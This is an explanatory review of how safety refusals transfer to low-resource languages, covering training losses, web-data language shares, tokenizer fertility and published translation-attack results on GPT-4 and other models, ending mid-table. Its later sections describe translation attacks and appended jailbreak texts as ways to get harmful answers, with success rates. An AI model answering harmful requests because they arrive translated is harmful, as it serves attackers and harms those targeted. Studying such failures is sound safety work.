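# Cross-lingual transfer of safety refusals to low-resource scripts and the effect of tokenizer fertility

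## Safety training, refusals and low-resource languages

Large language models are programs that predict text. Companies that build chat assistants on them also train the models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Most of the text used in this training is English, but people write to the models in hundreds of languages. If a model refuses a request in English, does it also refuse an accurate translation of that request in Amharic, Khmer or Tajik?

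Refusals learned in safety training often do not carry over to low-resource languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested translated harmful requests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model that Alibaba released in 2024. The model complied with 4.9% of the requests in English, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. One model of that size and age cannot represent current systems, but a gap this wide needs explaining. Translating a request into a language in which the model is less likely to refuse is called a translation attack, and researchers have measured such attacks since 2023.

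### How a model learns to refuse

A model is first pre-trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next token, the unit of text it reads, which can be a word, part of a word, a character or a single byte. After pre-training, it can continue a text in any language it has seen enough of, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline harmful requests. In instruction tuning, developers collect instructions with good answers and train the model to produce those answers. Safety fine-tuning then teaches it to decline harmful requests. Developers have three common ways of doing this, which they often combine.

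Supervised fine-tuning works by example. Developers pair each harmful request *x* with an answer *y* that declines it, and adjust the model's parameters θ to make that answer more probable. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, use the ordinary next-token loss for this, counted over the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the answer *y* after the request *x*.

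Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one, *y*⁺, over the worse one, *y*⁻. For a harmful request the better answer is normally a refusal. Developers fit a reward model *R*, a separate network that gives each answer a score, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(R(x,y^{+}) - R(x,y^{-})\big)$$

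where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and training raises the average value of

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

The subtracted term penalises the model for drifting from its supervised version, and β sets the penalty's strength. Without this penalty, training tends to produce strange answers that the reward model scores too highly.

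Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same comparisons but does without the reward model. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right)$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the model from before this step. Relative to that copy, the preferred answer has to gain more probability than the rejected one.

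These formulas have no term for language. If every training pair is in English, training directly changes only the probability of English answers to English requests. The model then refuses a Khmer request only if the changed parameters also affect how it responds to Khmer.

### Which languages the data come from

Much pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes archives of web pages. Its pages make up over 95% of the pre-training text of OLMo 2, an open model with fully documented data, according to *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2025). Most developers do not publish the mix of data they train on, so a language's share of web text is the best available estimate of its share of other models' training data.

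Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) report in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that English accounted for 40.58% of the pages in the July 2026 crawl. Smaller languages have much smaller shares. In *M-GATE*, a test of language proficiency in 30 languages, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) report that a crawl earlier that year was 41.06% English, 5.98% German, 0.37% Thai and 0.009% Khmer, or roughly 4,500 English pages for every Khmer page. Yamaguchi and colleagues list Amharic and Hausa at 0.0032% each in a 2025 crawl.

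Common Crawl's language shares count pages, not tokens, because an automatic detector assigns each page to its main language. Burkert and colleagues also warn that the detector probably misses pages in non-Latin scripts. The true shares for Khmer and Amharic may well be higher, though the undercount would have to be enormous to change the overall pattern.

The little text available can also be narrow. *FineWeb-2* is a cleaned web corpus that developers use for training, and *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traces 6.8% of the corpus's Khmer pages, 6.5% of its Amharic pages and 7.0% of its Hausa pages to state media, compared with 0.2% of its Chinese pages.

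Data for the later stages are scarcer still. Across datasets of every kind on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, English-only material makes up 57.4% of the volume and Chinese 1.0%, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). English speakers are 18.5% of the world's population and Chinese speakers 14.3%. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that instruction data in underrepresented languages are often missing or too expensive to create, and that machine translation is not a dependable substitute. *Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one serious effort, the Soro models for Tajik, whose developers had 1.9 billion tokens of text and 40,000 instruction examples.

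Safety data lean furthest towards English. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024. Of these, 113 were in English only, 10 were in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with other languages. Only six of the 144 contained examples of good behaviour made for training, and most of the rest were tests. Researchers who need preference pairs in another language therefore tend to translate English ones, as *MPO* (2025) did with a sample from PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used English dataset of safety comparisons.

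Newer datasets have filled some of the gaps. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) list safety tests for Kazakh, several Southeast Asian languages, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. They also find that translating from English is still the main way to build such datasets.

Outsiders cannot always learn which languages a company's private safety data covers. Shen and colleagues point out that Meta did not disclose the languages in the safety data for its Llama 2 chat models. Published safety research also leans towards English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found a persistent and growing language gap.

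### Resource level, script and speakers

A low-resource language is one with little text and tooling available for training models. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual scale, which runs from 0 to 5. They measured plain text by the number of Wikipedia pages. They measured labelled data, which is text that people have annotated for some task, by the number of entries in the catalogues of the LDC and ELRA, two bodies that distribute language datasets. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) restates the scale's classes with the full language counts.

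| Class | What the languages in it have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost no text or labelled data | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Tajik, Bashkir, Khmer |
| 2 | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Amharic, Yoruba |
| 3 | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Thai, Belarusian |
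| 4 | Much text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Polish |
| 5 | A dominant web presence and heavy investment | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The scale is useful but rather crude, since it counts datasets without regard to their size. It also dates from 2020. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) argues for using Common Crawl sizes to revise the classes. Mortazavi and colleagues object to any single label, because shortages of raw text and of labelled data are separate problems. Persian, for example, has one corpus of 72.9 billion tokens but still lacks preference data.

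Resource level is easy to confuse with script. Hausa uses the Latin alphabet, yet its share of the web was no larger than Amharic's, which is written in the Ge'ez script. Thai has its own script and about forty times as many web pages as Khmer. Tajik and Persian are largely mutually intelligible, but Tajik uses Cyrillic and Persian uses the Arabic script, and the amount of text available in each differs enormously.

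The number of speakers is also a poor guide to a language's resource level. Tajik has 8.4 million native speakers and Bashkir has 1.1 million, yet both are in class 1. Icelandic has about four times Khmer's share of Common Crawl, with 370,000 speakers to Khmer's 17 million.

The compliance figures that Ivanova reports can be set against all three properties:

| Language | Script | Native speakers | Class | Harmful requests not refused |
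|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 380 million | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 5.1 million | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 47 million | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 1.1 million | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 8.4 million | 1 | 92.0% |

Resource class predicts the order of these five languages, while number of speakers and script do not. The three Cyrillic languages, for example, range from 24.7% to 92.0%. Five languages and one model are thin evidence, however, and Belarusian may owe some of its better result to its closeness to Russian, a class 4 language.

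### Transfer and its measures

In zero-shot transfer, a model learns a behaviour from examples in one language and shows it in another language in which it saw no such examples. For example, a model that has seen refusals only in English might still refuse in Tajik. If a company does not say which languages its safety data include, an outsider usually cannot tell whether a refusal in Thai came from transfer or from Thai examples. No one disputes that some transfer happens. *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early test of safety across languages, found some evidence that English safety training generalises, but not enough to make training in other languages unnecessary. Lemofouet and colleagues concluded three years later that the transfer is still unreliable.

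Studies measure the failures in different ways. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, as judged by a person or another model that the study specifies. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, whether or not the answer is useful.

If a model receives 100 harmful requests in some language, refuses 50, gives harmful answers to 20, and replies to the other 30 with nonsense or something off-topic, its attack success rate is 20%. Its compliance rate, which counts every reply that isn't a refusal, is 50%. Shen and colleagues use the harmful rate, which excludes the irrelevant answers and so gives 20 out of 70, or 29%. For Belarusian, Ivanova found a compliance rate of about 24% and an attack success rate of 16%. A model tends to produce more nonsense in languages it handles poorly, so the choice of measure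 matters most in the languages where the question of whether refusals transfer is most pressing.

None of these rates measures over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. A model that refused every message in Khmer would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless to Khmer speakers. Testing for over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless requests in the same language.

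### Three candidate explanations

A model may have been trained on too little text in a language to detect that a request in it is harmful. Shen and colleagues favour this explanation and locate the bottleneck in pre-training. Burkert and colleagues found a similar dependence on text supply in translation, where quality has a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share. If the shortage of pre-training text is the cause, safety examples in Khmer should help little until the model has been trained on more Khmer, and many of the failures to refuse should come with confused answers. The refusal gap should also shrink as models improve at low-resource languages. Burkert and colleagues found such improvement in translation, where the low-resource penalty narrowed with successive releases.

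The model may also understand the request well enough, but nothing in its training has linked requests in that language to refusing. The counts of safety datasets make this lack of safety data a plausible cause. If it is the cause, the model would give fluent, relevant and harmful answers, and a moderate number of safety examples in the language should fix the problem.

The remaining possible explanation is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. Tokenizers often cut words in low-resource languages into more pieces than English words. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility, and *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B* (2026) measured 2.61 for Tajik and 1.30 for English in one recent model. On this account, splitting weakens refusals because the model has to build the meaning of a harmful word from fragments that carry little meaning alone. If so,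 changing the tokenizer while holding the training text fixed should change how often the model refuses.

Lemofouet and colleagues name all three causes, and more than one may apply. The causes are hard to separate because they all stem from a shortage of text. Developers build a tokenizer from a sample of text, so a language with few pages gets few tokens of its own, and it usually has few safety examples as well. Comparing Hausa and Amharic, which have equal measured web shares but different scripts, tests the tokenizer's effect only loosely, because the language detector probably undercounts Amharic.

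## How tokenizers split different scripts

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, its vocabulary, which developers choose before they train the model. Current models have vocabularies of roughly 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Languages get very unequal shares of the vocabulary, so a sentence that takes four tokens in English may take twenty in another language.

Most developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a way to compress data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, so that a translation program with a limited vocabulary could handle words it had never seen.

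### Byte-pair encoding

BPE learns its vocabulary from a sample of text:

1. Split every word of the sample into single characters and put each distinct character in the vocabulary.
2. Count all pairs of neighbouring symbols inside words and find the most frequent pair.
3. Replace that pair everywhere with one new symbol, and add the symbol to the vocabulary.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

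The final vocabulary size is the number of starting characters plus the number of merges. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the merges it has learned. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy sample of four words, *low*, *lowest*, *newer* and *wider*. From these, the tokenizer learns merges that form *low* and the ending *er*, so it can split *lower*, which is not in the sample, into those two tokens.

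Each merge joins the most frequent pair of symbols in the whole sample, whatever its language. If a developer sampled pages in the proportions of the web crawl that Burkert and colleagues measured, a pair that occurred once on every Khmer page would be no more frequent than a pair that occurred once on one in every 4,500 English pages. A script that is rare in the sample therefore gets few merges, and its words stay split into small pieces.

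### From characters to bytes

A tokenizer that starts from characters has no token for a character missing from its sample. Many current tokenizers avoid this by starting from bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. A byte has 256 possible values, so 256 starting symbols cover every script. *Inherited Weights* (2026), a comparison of seven tokenizers, notes that byte-level tokenizers never produce an "unknown" token.

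Unknown tokens are rare in other designs too. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) ran two multilingual tokenizers over 5,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages and found no unknown tokens. Both tokenizers covered all of the scripts, but they differed in how finely they split the text.

UTF-8, the usual standard for storing text, uses one byte for a basic Latin letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for a character in Devanagari (the script of Hindi and Nepali), Khmer, Thai or Ethiopic (also called Ge'ez, the script of Amharic). A byte-level tokenizer starts from these bytes, so before any merging, a Khmer word has three times as many symbols as an English word with the same number of characters. The tokenizer needs two merges to rebuild one Khmer character.

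### A worked example

The sentence "the tea is hot" translates into Amharic as ሻዩ ትኩስ ነው. Suppose the sample contains *the* 50 times, *is* 30 times, *tea* 12 times, *hot* 8 times and the whole Amharic sentence 3 times. The tokenizer starts from the 256 bytes and can make eight merges. If two pairs are equally frequent, it merges the one that appears first in the sample.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
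|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t + h | 50 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 50 | the |
| 3 | i + s | 30 | is |
| 4 | t + e | 12 | te |
| 5 | te + a | 12 | tea |
| 6 | h + o | 8 | ho |
| 7 | ho + t | 8 | hot |
| 8 | E1 + 88 | 6 | the first two bytes of ሻ and of ስ |

E1 and 88 are byte values in hexadecimal. The English sentence now takes four tokens, one for each word. The Amharic sentence has 7 characters and therefore 21 bytes. Only the eighth merge applies to it, in two places, which leaves 19 tokens. These counts exclude spaces, which real tokenizers usually attach to the following word.

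If the sample had contained the Amharic sentence 100 times, the pair E1 + 88 would have had a count of 200 and been merged first. Even then, Amharic would have needed a larger share of the merges, because turning these three Amharic words into single tokens takes 15 merges, while the four English words take only 7.

### Cuts before the merging starts

Scarce text is one cause of heavy splitting. Another is the fixed rule that most tokenizers use to cut text into words before any merging, because no merge can then join two words. The rule in GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Devanagari and related scripts, most vowels are marks attached to a consonant. Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number and a type, does not class these marks as letters, so the rule cuts the Nepali word नेपाली (*nepālī*, "Nepali") into six pieces.

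Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, worked out what this costs. BPE merges only within the pieces, so for any text *s* the number of tokens *T*(*s*) cannot fall below the number of pieces *P*(*s*):

$$|T(s)| \ge |P(s)|$$

If a tokenizer's splitting rule excludes vowel marks, Nepali needs at least 4.67 tokens per word, compared with 1.14 under a rule that accepts them. Regmi and colleagues trained two tokenizers that differed only in this rule and measured 4.78 and 1.58 tokens per word. Raising the Nepali share of the training sample from 5% to 95% changed tokens per word by 1.7% under the rule that excludes vowel marks and by 33.9% under the rule that accepts them. A developer who saw the higher count might easily blame a lack of Nepali text, as Regmi and colleagues did until more text failed to help.

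All 17 languages they checked whose scripts use such marks have the problem, including Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese. Latin and Cyrillic text does not have it. Amharic does not have it either, because each Ethiopic character includes its vowel and counts as one letter, so its heavy splitting must come from missing merges. OpenAI corrected the rule in the tokenizer for its 2024 model GPT-4o, but Regmi and colleagues still found the old kind of rule in 63.3% of 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face.

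*Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) trained tokenizers in the same way for different languages and found that they still compressed some languages better than others. Training on translations of the same text barely reduced the differences, but allowing merges across spaces reduced them substantially.

### Fertility and token premium

For a text in language *L* with *N*(*L*) tokens and *W*(*L*) words, fertility is

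$$F(L) = \frac{N(L)}{W(L)}$$

The token premium compares the same content in two languages, so it needs a text and its translation:

$$P(L) = \frac{N(L)}{N(\text{English})}$$

In the worked example, English has a fertility of 4/4 = 1 and Amharic has a fertility of 19/3 ≈ 6.3. The token premium of Amharic is 19/4 = 4.75, which is lower than the ratio of the two fertilities because Amharic expresses "the" with an ending and so needs three words instead of four.

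Published figures sometimes conflate these two ratios. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) measures 19 African languages on FLORES, a collection of sentences professionally translated into about 200 languages, and calls the ratio of fertilities the premium. That ratio probably overstates how many extra tokens a text needs in languages that pack more meaning into each word, such as Amharic or Zulu. The paper's ranking of languages is more dependable, since Somide found nearly the same pattern in news text, with a correlation of 0.998 over 12 languages.

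### Scripts without spaces

Thai, Khmer, Lao and Burmese use spaces between phrases rather than between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces counts a whole phrase as one word. If a tokenizer split a ten-word Thai phrase into one token per word, its measured fertility would be 10 instead of 1.

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines fertility per space-separated word, although its 38 languages include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, which put spaces between phrases rather than words. Its fertility values for these languages therefore partly measure phrase length.

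To get round the problem, *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the web corpus of that name, first splits the text into words with a separate program for each language. This keeps the definition of fertility intact, but the result depends on how well that program works. Regmi and colleagues leave fertility undefined for these scripts and report tokens per 100 characters. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) also counts characters for them.

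Tokens per character is a fair measure for comparing two tokenizers on one language, but not for comparing two languages, because languages differ in how much a character conveys. Burkert and colleagues found that Google's tokenizer uses 3.2 times as many tokens per character for Chinese as for English, but Chinese needs far fewer characters to say the same thing. Comparisons between languages also need to use the same unit. Gubler measured 0.37 tokens per character for Thai with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3, and 1.3 tokens per word for English with an OpenAI tokenizer. Comparing those two numbers directly would wrongly suggest that Thai needs fewer tokens than English.

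The token premium avoids both difficulties because it requires no word or character counts, but it does require good translations. *Inherited Weights* used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has legally reviewed versions in all 31 of the paper's languages. Such texts are scarce for many smaller languages, and the Declaration's formal legal prose is not much like what people type into a chat assistant.

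### Measured values

Gubler traces the use of fertility to compare languages to a 2019 blog post by Judit Ács on BERT, an early language model from Google. *How Good Is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021) then linked the quality of a multilingual model's tokenizer in a language to the model's performance in that language. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 languages and showed that people pay more for the same service if their language is split into many tokens. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that some languages needed up to about 15 times as many tokens as others for the same content.

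Tokenizers have since improved a great deal, but unevenly. Gubler found that GPT-2's tokenizer covered 1.7 bytes of Hindi per token, little more than half a character, while Gemma 3's covers 9.3. The figure for English rose by less than a tenth over the same period. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports a token premium for Hindi of 4.78 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.57 with GPT-4o's, which OpenAI also used for GPT-5.

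Burkert and colleagues measured the tokenizers of models available in mid-2026. Their ratios compare each language's tokens per character with English's, so they are better for comparing tokenizers than for comparing languages. Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, uses the same script as Amharic.

| Tokenizer | German | Thai | Khmer | Tigrinya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini and Gemma | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
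| OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Anthropic Claude 4.7 and 4.8 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.6 and 3.7-max | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 to v4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Mistral | 1.1 | 2.7 | 13.1 | 10.8 |

The Khmer figure varies sixfold between tokenizers, so heavy splitting is not a fixed property of the script. A lower ratio doesn't always mean less splitting, because the ratio also falls when a tokenizer gets worse at English. Khmer's ratio fell from 4.7 in Claude 4.5 and 4.6 to 3.5 in the next two versions. In the same measurements, a token still covers about 0.9 Khmer characters, but its coverage of English fell from 4.2 characters to 3.1.

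Script still matters a good deal. Hausa and Amharic have equal measured shares of the web, but Somide found that their fertility on the GPT-5 tokenizer was 1.35 and 7.36 times that of English, respectively. Hausa shares an alphabet with English and other European languages, so it can reuse tokens that the tokenizer learned from them. Bambara, a language of Mali, has a ratio of 1.98 when written in Latin letters and 8.92 in N'Ko, a West African script. N'Ko letters take only two bytes each in UTF-8, so most of the difference comes from a lack of merges rather than the length of the encoding.

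A larger vocabulary helps with a script only if its designers allocate tokens to that script. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) reports that Qwen2.5, which has about 152,000 tokens, needs 3.48 times more inference steps (one step per token) for Amharic text than it does with added Amharic tokens. In Somide's comparison, Gemma 4 has 262,000 tokens and an Amharic ratio of 2.47, while Aya Expanse, which Cohere designed for multilingual use, has 255,000 tokens and a ratio of 8.06. The order changes again for N'Ko, where Qwen 3 has a ratio of 5.96 and the ten other tokenizers, some with far larger vocabularies, all lie between 8.62 and 8.92.

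### What splitting costs

Companies usually charge per token, so at equal prices the token premium is also the ratio of costs. The premium also reduces, by the same factor, how much text fits in the context window, which is the number of tokens a model can handle at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o, so a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much Bengali text as 82,000 tokens would hold in English. On Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B the premium is about 4.5, so a window of the same size would hold the equivalent of roughly 28,000 English tokens. Answers also take longer, because a model produces them one token at a time.

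Somide estimates that a service answering a million queries a month on GPT-5 would cost $183,000 a year in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. The calculation assumes the same number of words in both languages, so the Amharic figure is probably too high, but the true difference would still be large.

The effect of splitting on accuracy is harder to establish. In Burkert and colleagues' tests, a model translated English sentences into another language and back, and judges scored how much of the meaning survived. On the harder sentences, the Mistral and NVIDIA models, whose tokenizers split Khmer most heavily, scored between 0.02 and 0.39 out of 1 for Khmer, and every other model scored at least 0.45. MiniMax M3, whose tokenizer has the next highest Khmer ratio, 8.5, scored 0.69. A shortage of Khmer text could account for both the heavy splitting and the low scores.

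Somide found no general link between splitting and accuracy. Across 15 African languages, the correlation between fertility ratio and GPT-4o's score on three benchmarks was 0.039. The model averaged only 37.0% in Wolof, which has a low ratio of 1.52, but 59.3% in Amharic, which is heavily split. Somide attributes the differences in score to the amount of training text. The test is weak, however, because the other 14 languages were split much less than Amharic, with ratios between 1.35 and 2.26.

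*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) examines why models predict text less well in languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts, than in languages such as English. It attributes the gap mainly to scarce training data. The gap shrank most when both kinds of language had training sets of equal size, adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. The paper also found some evidence that tokenizer quality matters. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) objects that counts of characters, words or tokens are all unreliable measures of how much information a training set holds, because word structure and tokenization affect those counts.

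Experiments that change only the tokenizer can separate the two causes, and the few that exist suggest that the tokenizer has a small effect. *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) changes the second step of BPE so that each merge is chosen to improve compression for the language the tokenizer currently compresses worst. Token counts became much more even across languages, but changes in accuracy were within the margin of error for nearly all of the 22 languages tested.

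Regmi and colleagues trained three small models of 268 million parameters on Nepali and English. They scored each by the number of bits it needed to predict one byte of unseen text, where lower is better. With the same number of training tokens, the model with the corrected word rule needed 0.3899 bits for Nepali and the model with the old rule needed 0.4080. Part of that advantage came from reading more text, since each of the corrected model's tokens covers more. A third model used the old rule but read as much text as the corrected one, which took 1.59 times as much computing. It needed 0.3925 bits, and the remaining difference of 0.65%, from a single training run, could be chance. In English, the third model beat the corrected one, as expected given its extra computing.

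## How often models answer translated harmful requests

In two studies from October 2023, researchers measured translation attacks by translating a fixed set of English requests, sending them to a model and counting the harmful answers. Most later tests use the same design with newer models and other languages.

### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, started from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests in English. They translated each request into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent it to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and translated the answer back. Human annotators decided whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it or given an unclear answer. The results for seven of the languages were:

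| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 85.96% | 3.66% |
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |

The attack success rates of the other six ranged from 0.58% in Italian to 7.12% in Hebrew.

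The ranking of languages depends on the measure. Hmong had the highest compliance rate, 95%, because GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests. But Hmong's attack success rate was only about half of Zulu's, because two thirds of the answers were unclear. In many of these answers, GPT-4 just named the language or translated the request into English.

The study is best known for a higher figure, a success rate of 79% for low-resource languages. This is a combined rate, in which a request counts as a success if at least one language in the group draws a harmful answer:

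$$\text{combined rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{l \in G} s_{i,l}$$

Here *N* is the number of requests, *G* is the group of languages, and *s*<sub>i,l</sub> is 1 if request *i* gets a harmful answer in language *l* and 0 otherwise. If two of ten requests get harmful answers only in Zulu and three others only in Hmong, the single-language rates are 20% and 30%, and the combined rate is 50%.

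The combined rate applies to an attacker who can try every language in a group and keep the best answer. It was 79.04% for the four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani), 21.92% for four medium-resource languages and 10.96% for the high-resource ones. For a single request in one language, the rate averaged 35% across the four low-resource languages.

If success in one language were independent of success in another, the combined rate for the four low-resource languages would be 84%. The measured rate of 79% is close to that, so GPT-4's refusal of a request in Zulu was only a weak sign that it would refuse the same request in Hmong.

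Yong and colleagues also tested four known jailbreaks, which reword a request or add instructions to get around a model's refusals. The best jailbreak succeeded with 55.77% of the English requests. Translating the requests into Zulu with a public translation service did almost as well on its own, at 53%. Zulu's rate is a fairer comparison than the combined rate, which allows four attempts at each request.

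Many of the harmful answers were coherent and relevant after translation back into English. Yong and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could understand the requests but its safety training had not carried over, which is consistent with a lack of safety data. The unclear answers in Hmong and Guarani are more consistent with poor comprehension, though bad machine translation could also have caused them.

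### Accidental and deliberate misuse

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) began with a pilot of 15 harmful requests in 30 languages. The pilot grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl into high-resource (above 1%), medium-resource (0.1% to 1%) and low-resource (below 0.1%). ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave harmful answers to an average of about 11% of requests in high-resource languages and 55% in low-resource languages.

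The main study used MultiJail, a new set of 315 English requests that native speakers translated into nine languages. Google Translate put the models' answers into English, and GPT-4 then judged them. In the pilot, GPT-4's judgements agreed closely with those of human annotators, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86.

Deng and colleagues distinguished accidental from deliberate misuse. In accidental misuse, people write in their own language and get past the model's safety training without trying to. The researchers simulated this by sending the translated requests alone. In deliberate misuse, an attacker adds a ready-made jailbreak text from the web, which the researchers left in English.

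| Languages | ChatGPT, accidental | GPT-4, accidental | ChatGPT, deliberate | GPT-4, deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high) | 4.34% | 3.60% | 81.90% | 40.21% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium) | 11.32% | 4.13% | 81.48% | 37.14% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low) | 14.92% | 10.16% | 79.37% | 44.76% |

With plain requests, the rate rises as language resources fall, but for ChatGPT this depends on Bengali alone. ChatGPT's rate was 28.25% in Bengali, 8.57% in Javanese and 7.94% in Swahili, so without Bengali its low-resource average would drop below its medium-resource average. The pattern is more consistent for GPT-4, which had a higher rate in each of the three low-resource languages than in any other language.

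A language's resource level made little difference once the requests included the jailbreak text. When Deng and colleagues translated that text too, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers outside English fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They suspect the rate fell because the model no longer fully understood the instructions.

The two studies seem to disagree about GPT-4, since one reports 79% for low-resource languages and the other 10%. Yet they tested the same version with the same kind of plain request, and their rates are similar in the six languages they share:

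| Language | AdvBench requests | MultiJail requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

Most of the gap between 79% and 10% therefore comes from the combined rate and the choice of languages. MultiJail doesn't include Zulu, Scots Gaelic or Hmong, the languages in which GPT-4 did worst, and Yong and colleagues classify Bengali as medium-resource. The translation method probably matters less, since ChatGPT's average rate rose only from 10.19% to 11.15% when Deng and colleagues replaced the human translations with Google's.

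They also tested open models, which had much more trouble with the languages. Llama 2's chat model gave harmful answers to only 1.69% of the requests in the three low-resource languages, but another 33.12% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. SeaLLM-v2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, gave harmful answers to 4.44% of requests in Thai and 6.03% in Javanese. In Swahili, which is not from its target region, 30.48% of its answers were harmful and another 64.13% were irrelevant or incoherent.

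### English jailbreaks and defences in other languages

Researchers develop most jailbreaks and defences on English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested some of them in ten languages on six models. They used AdvBench and 200 requests from HarmBench, a broader set, and GPT-4o judged the answers without translating them. For plain requests from HarmBench, the attack success rates in English and the three low-resource languages were:

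| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
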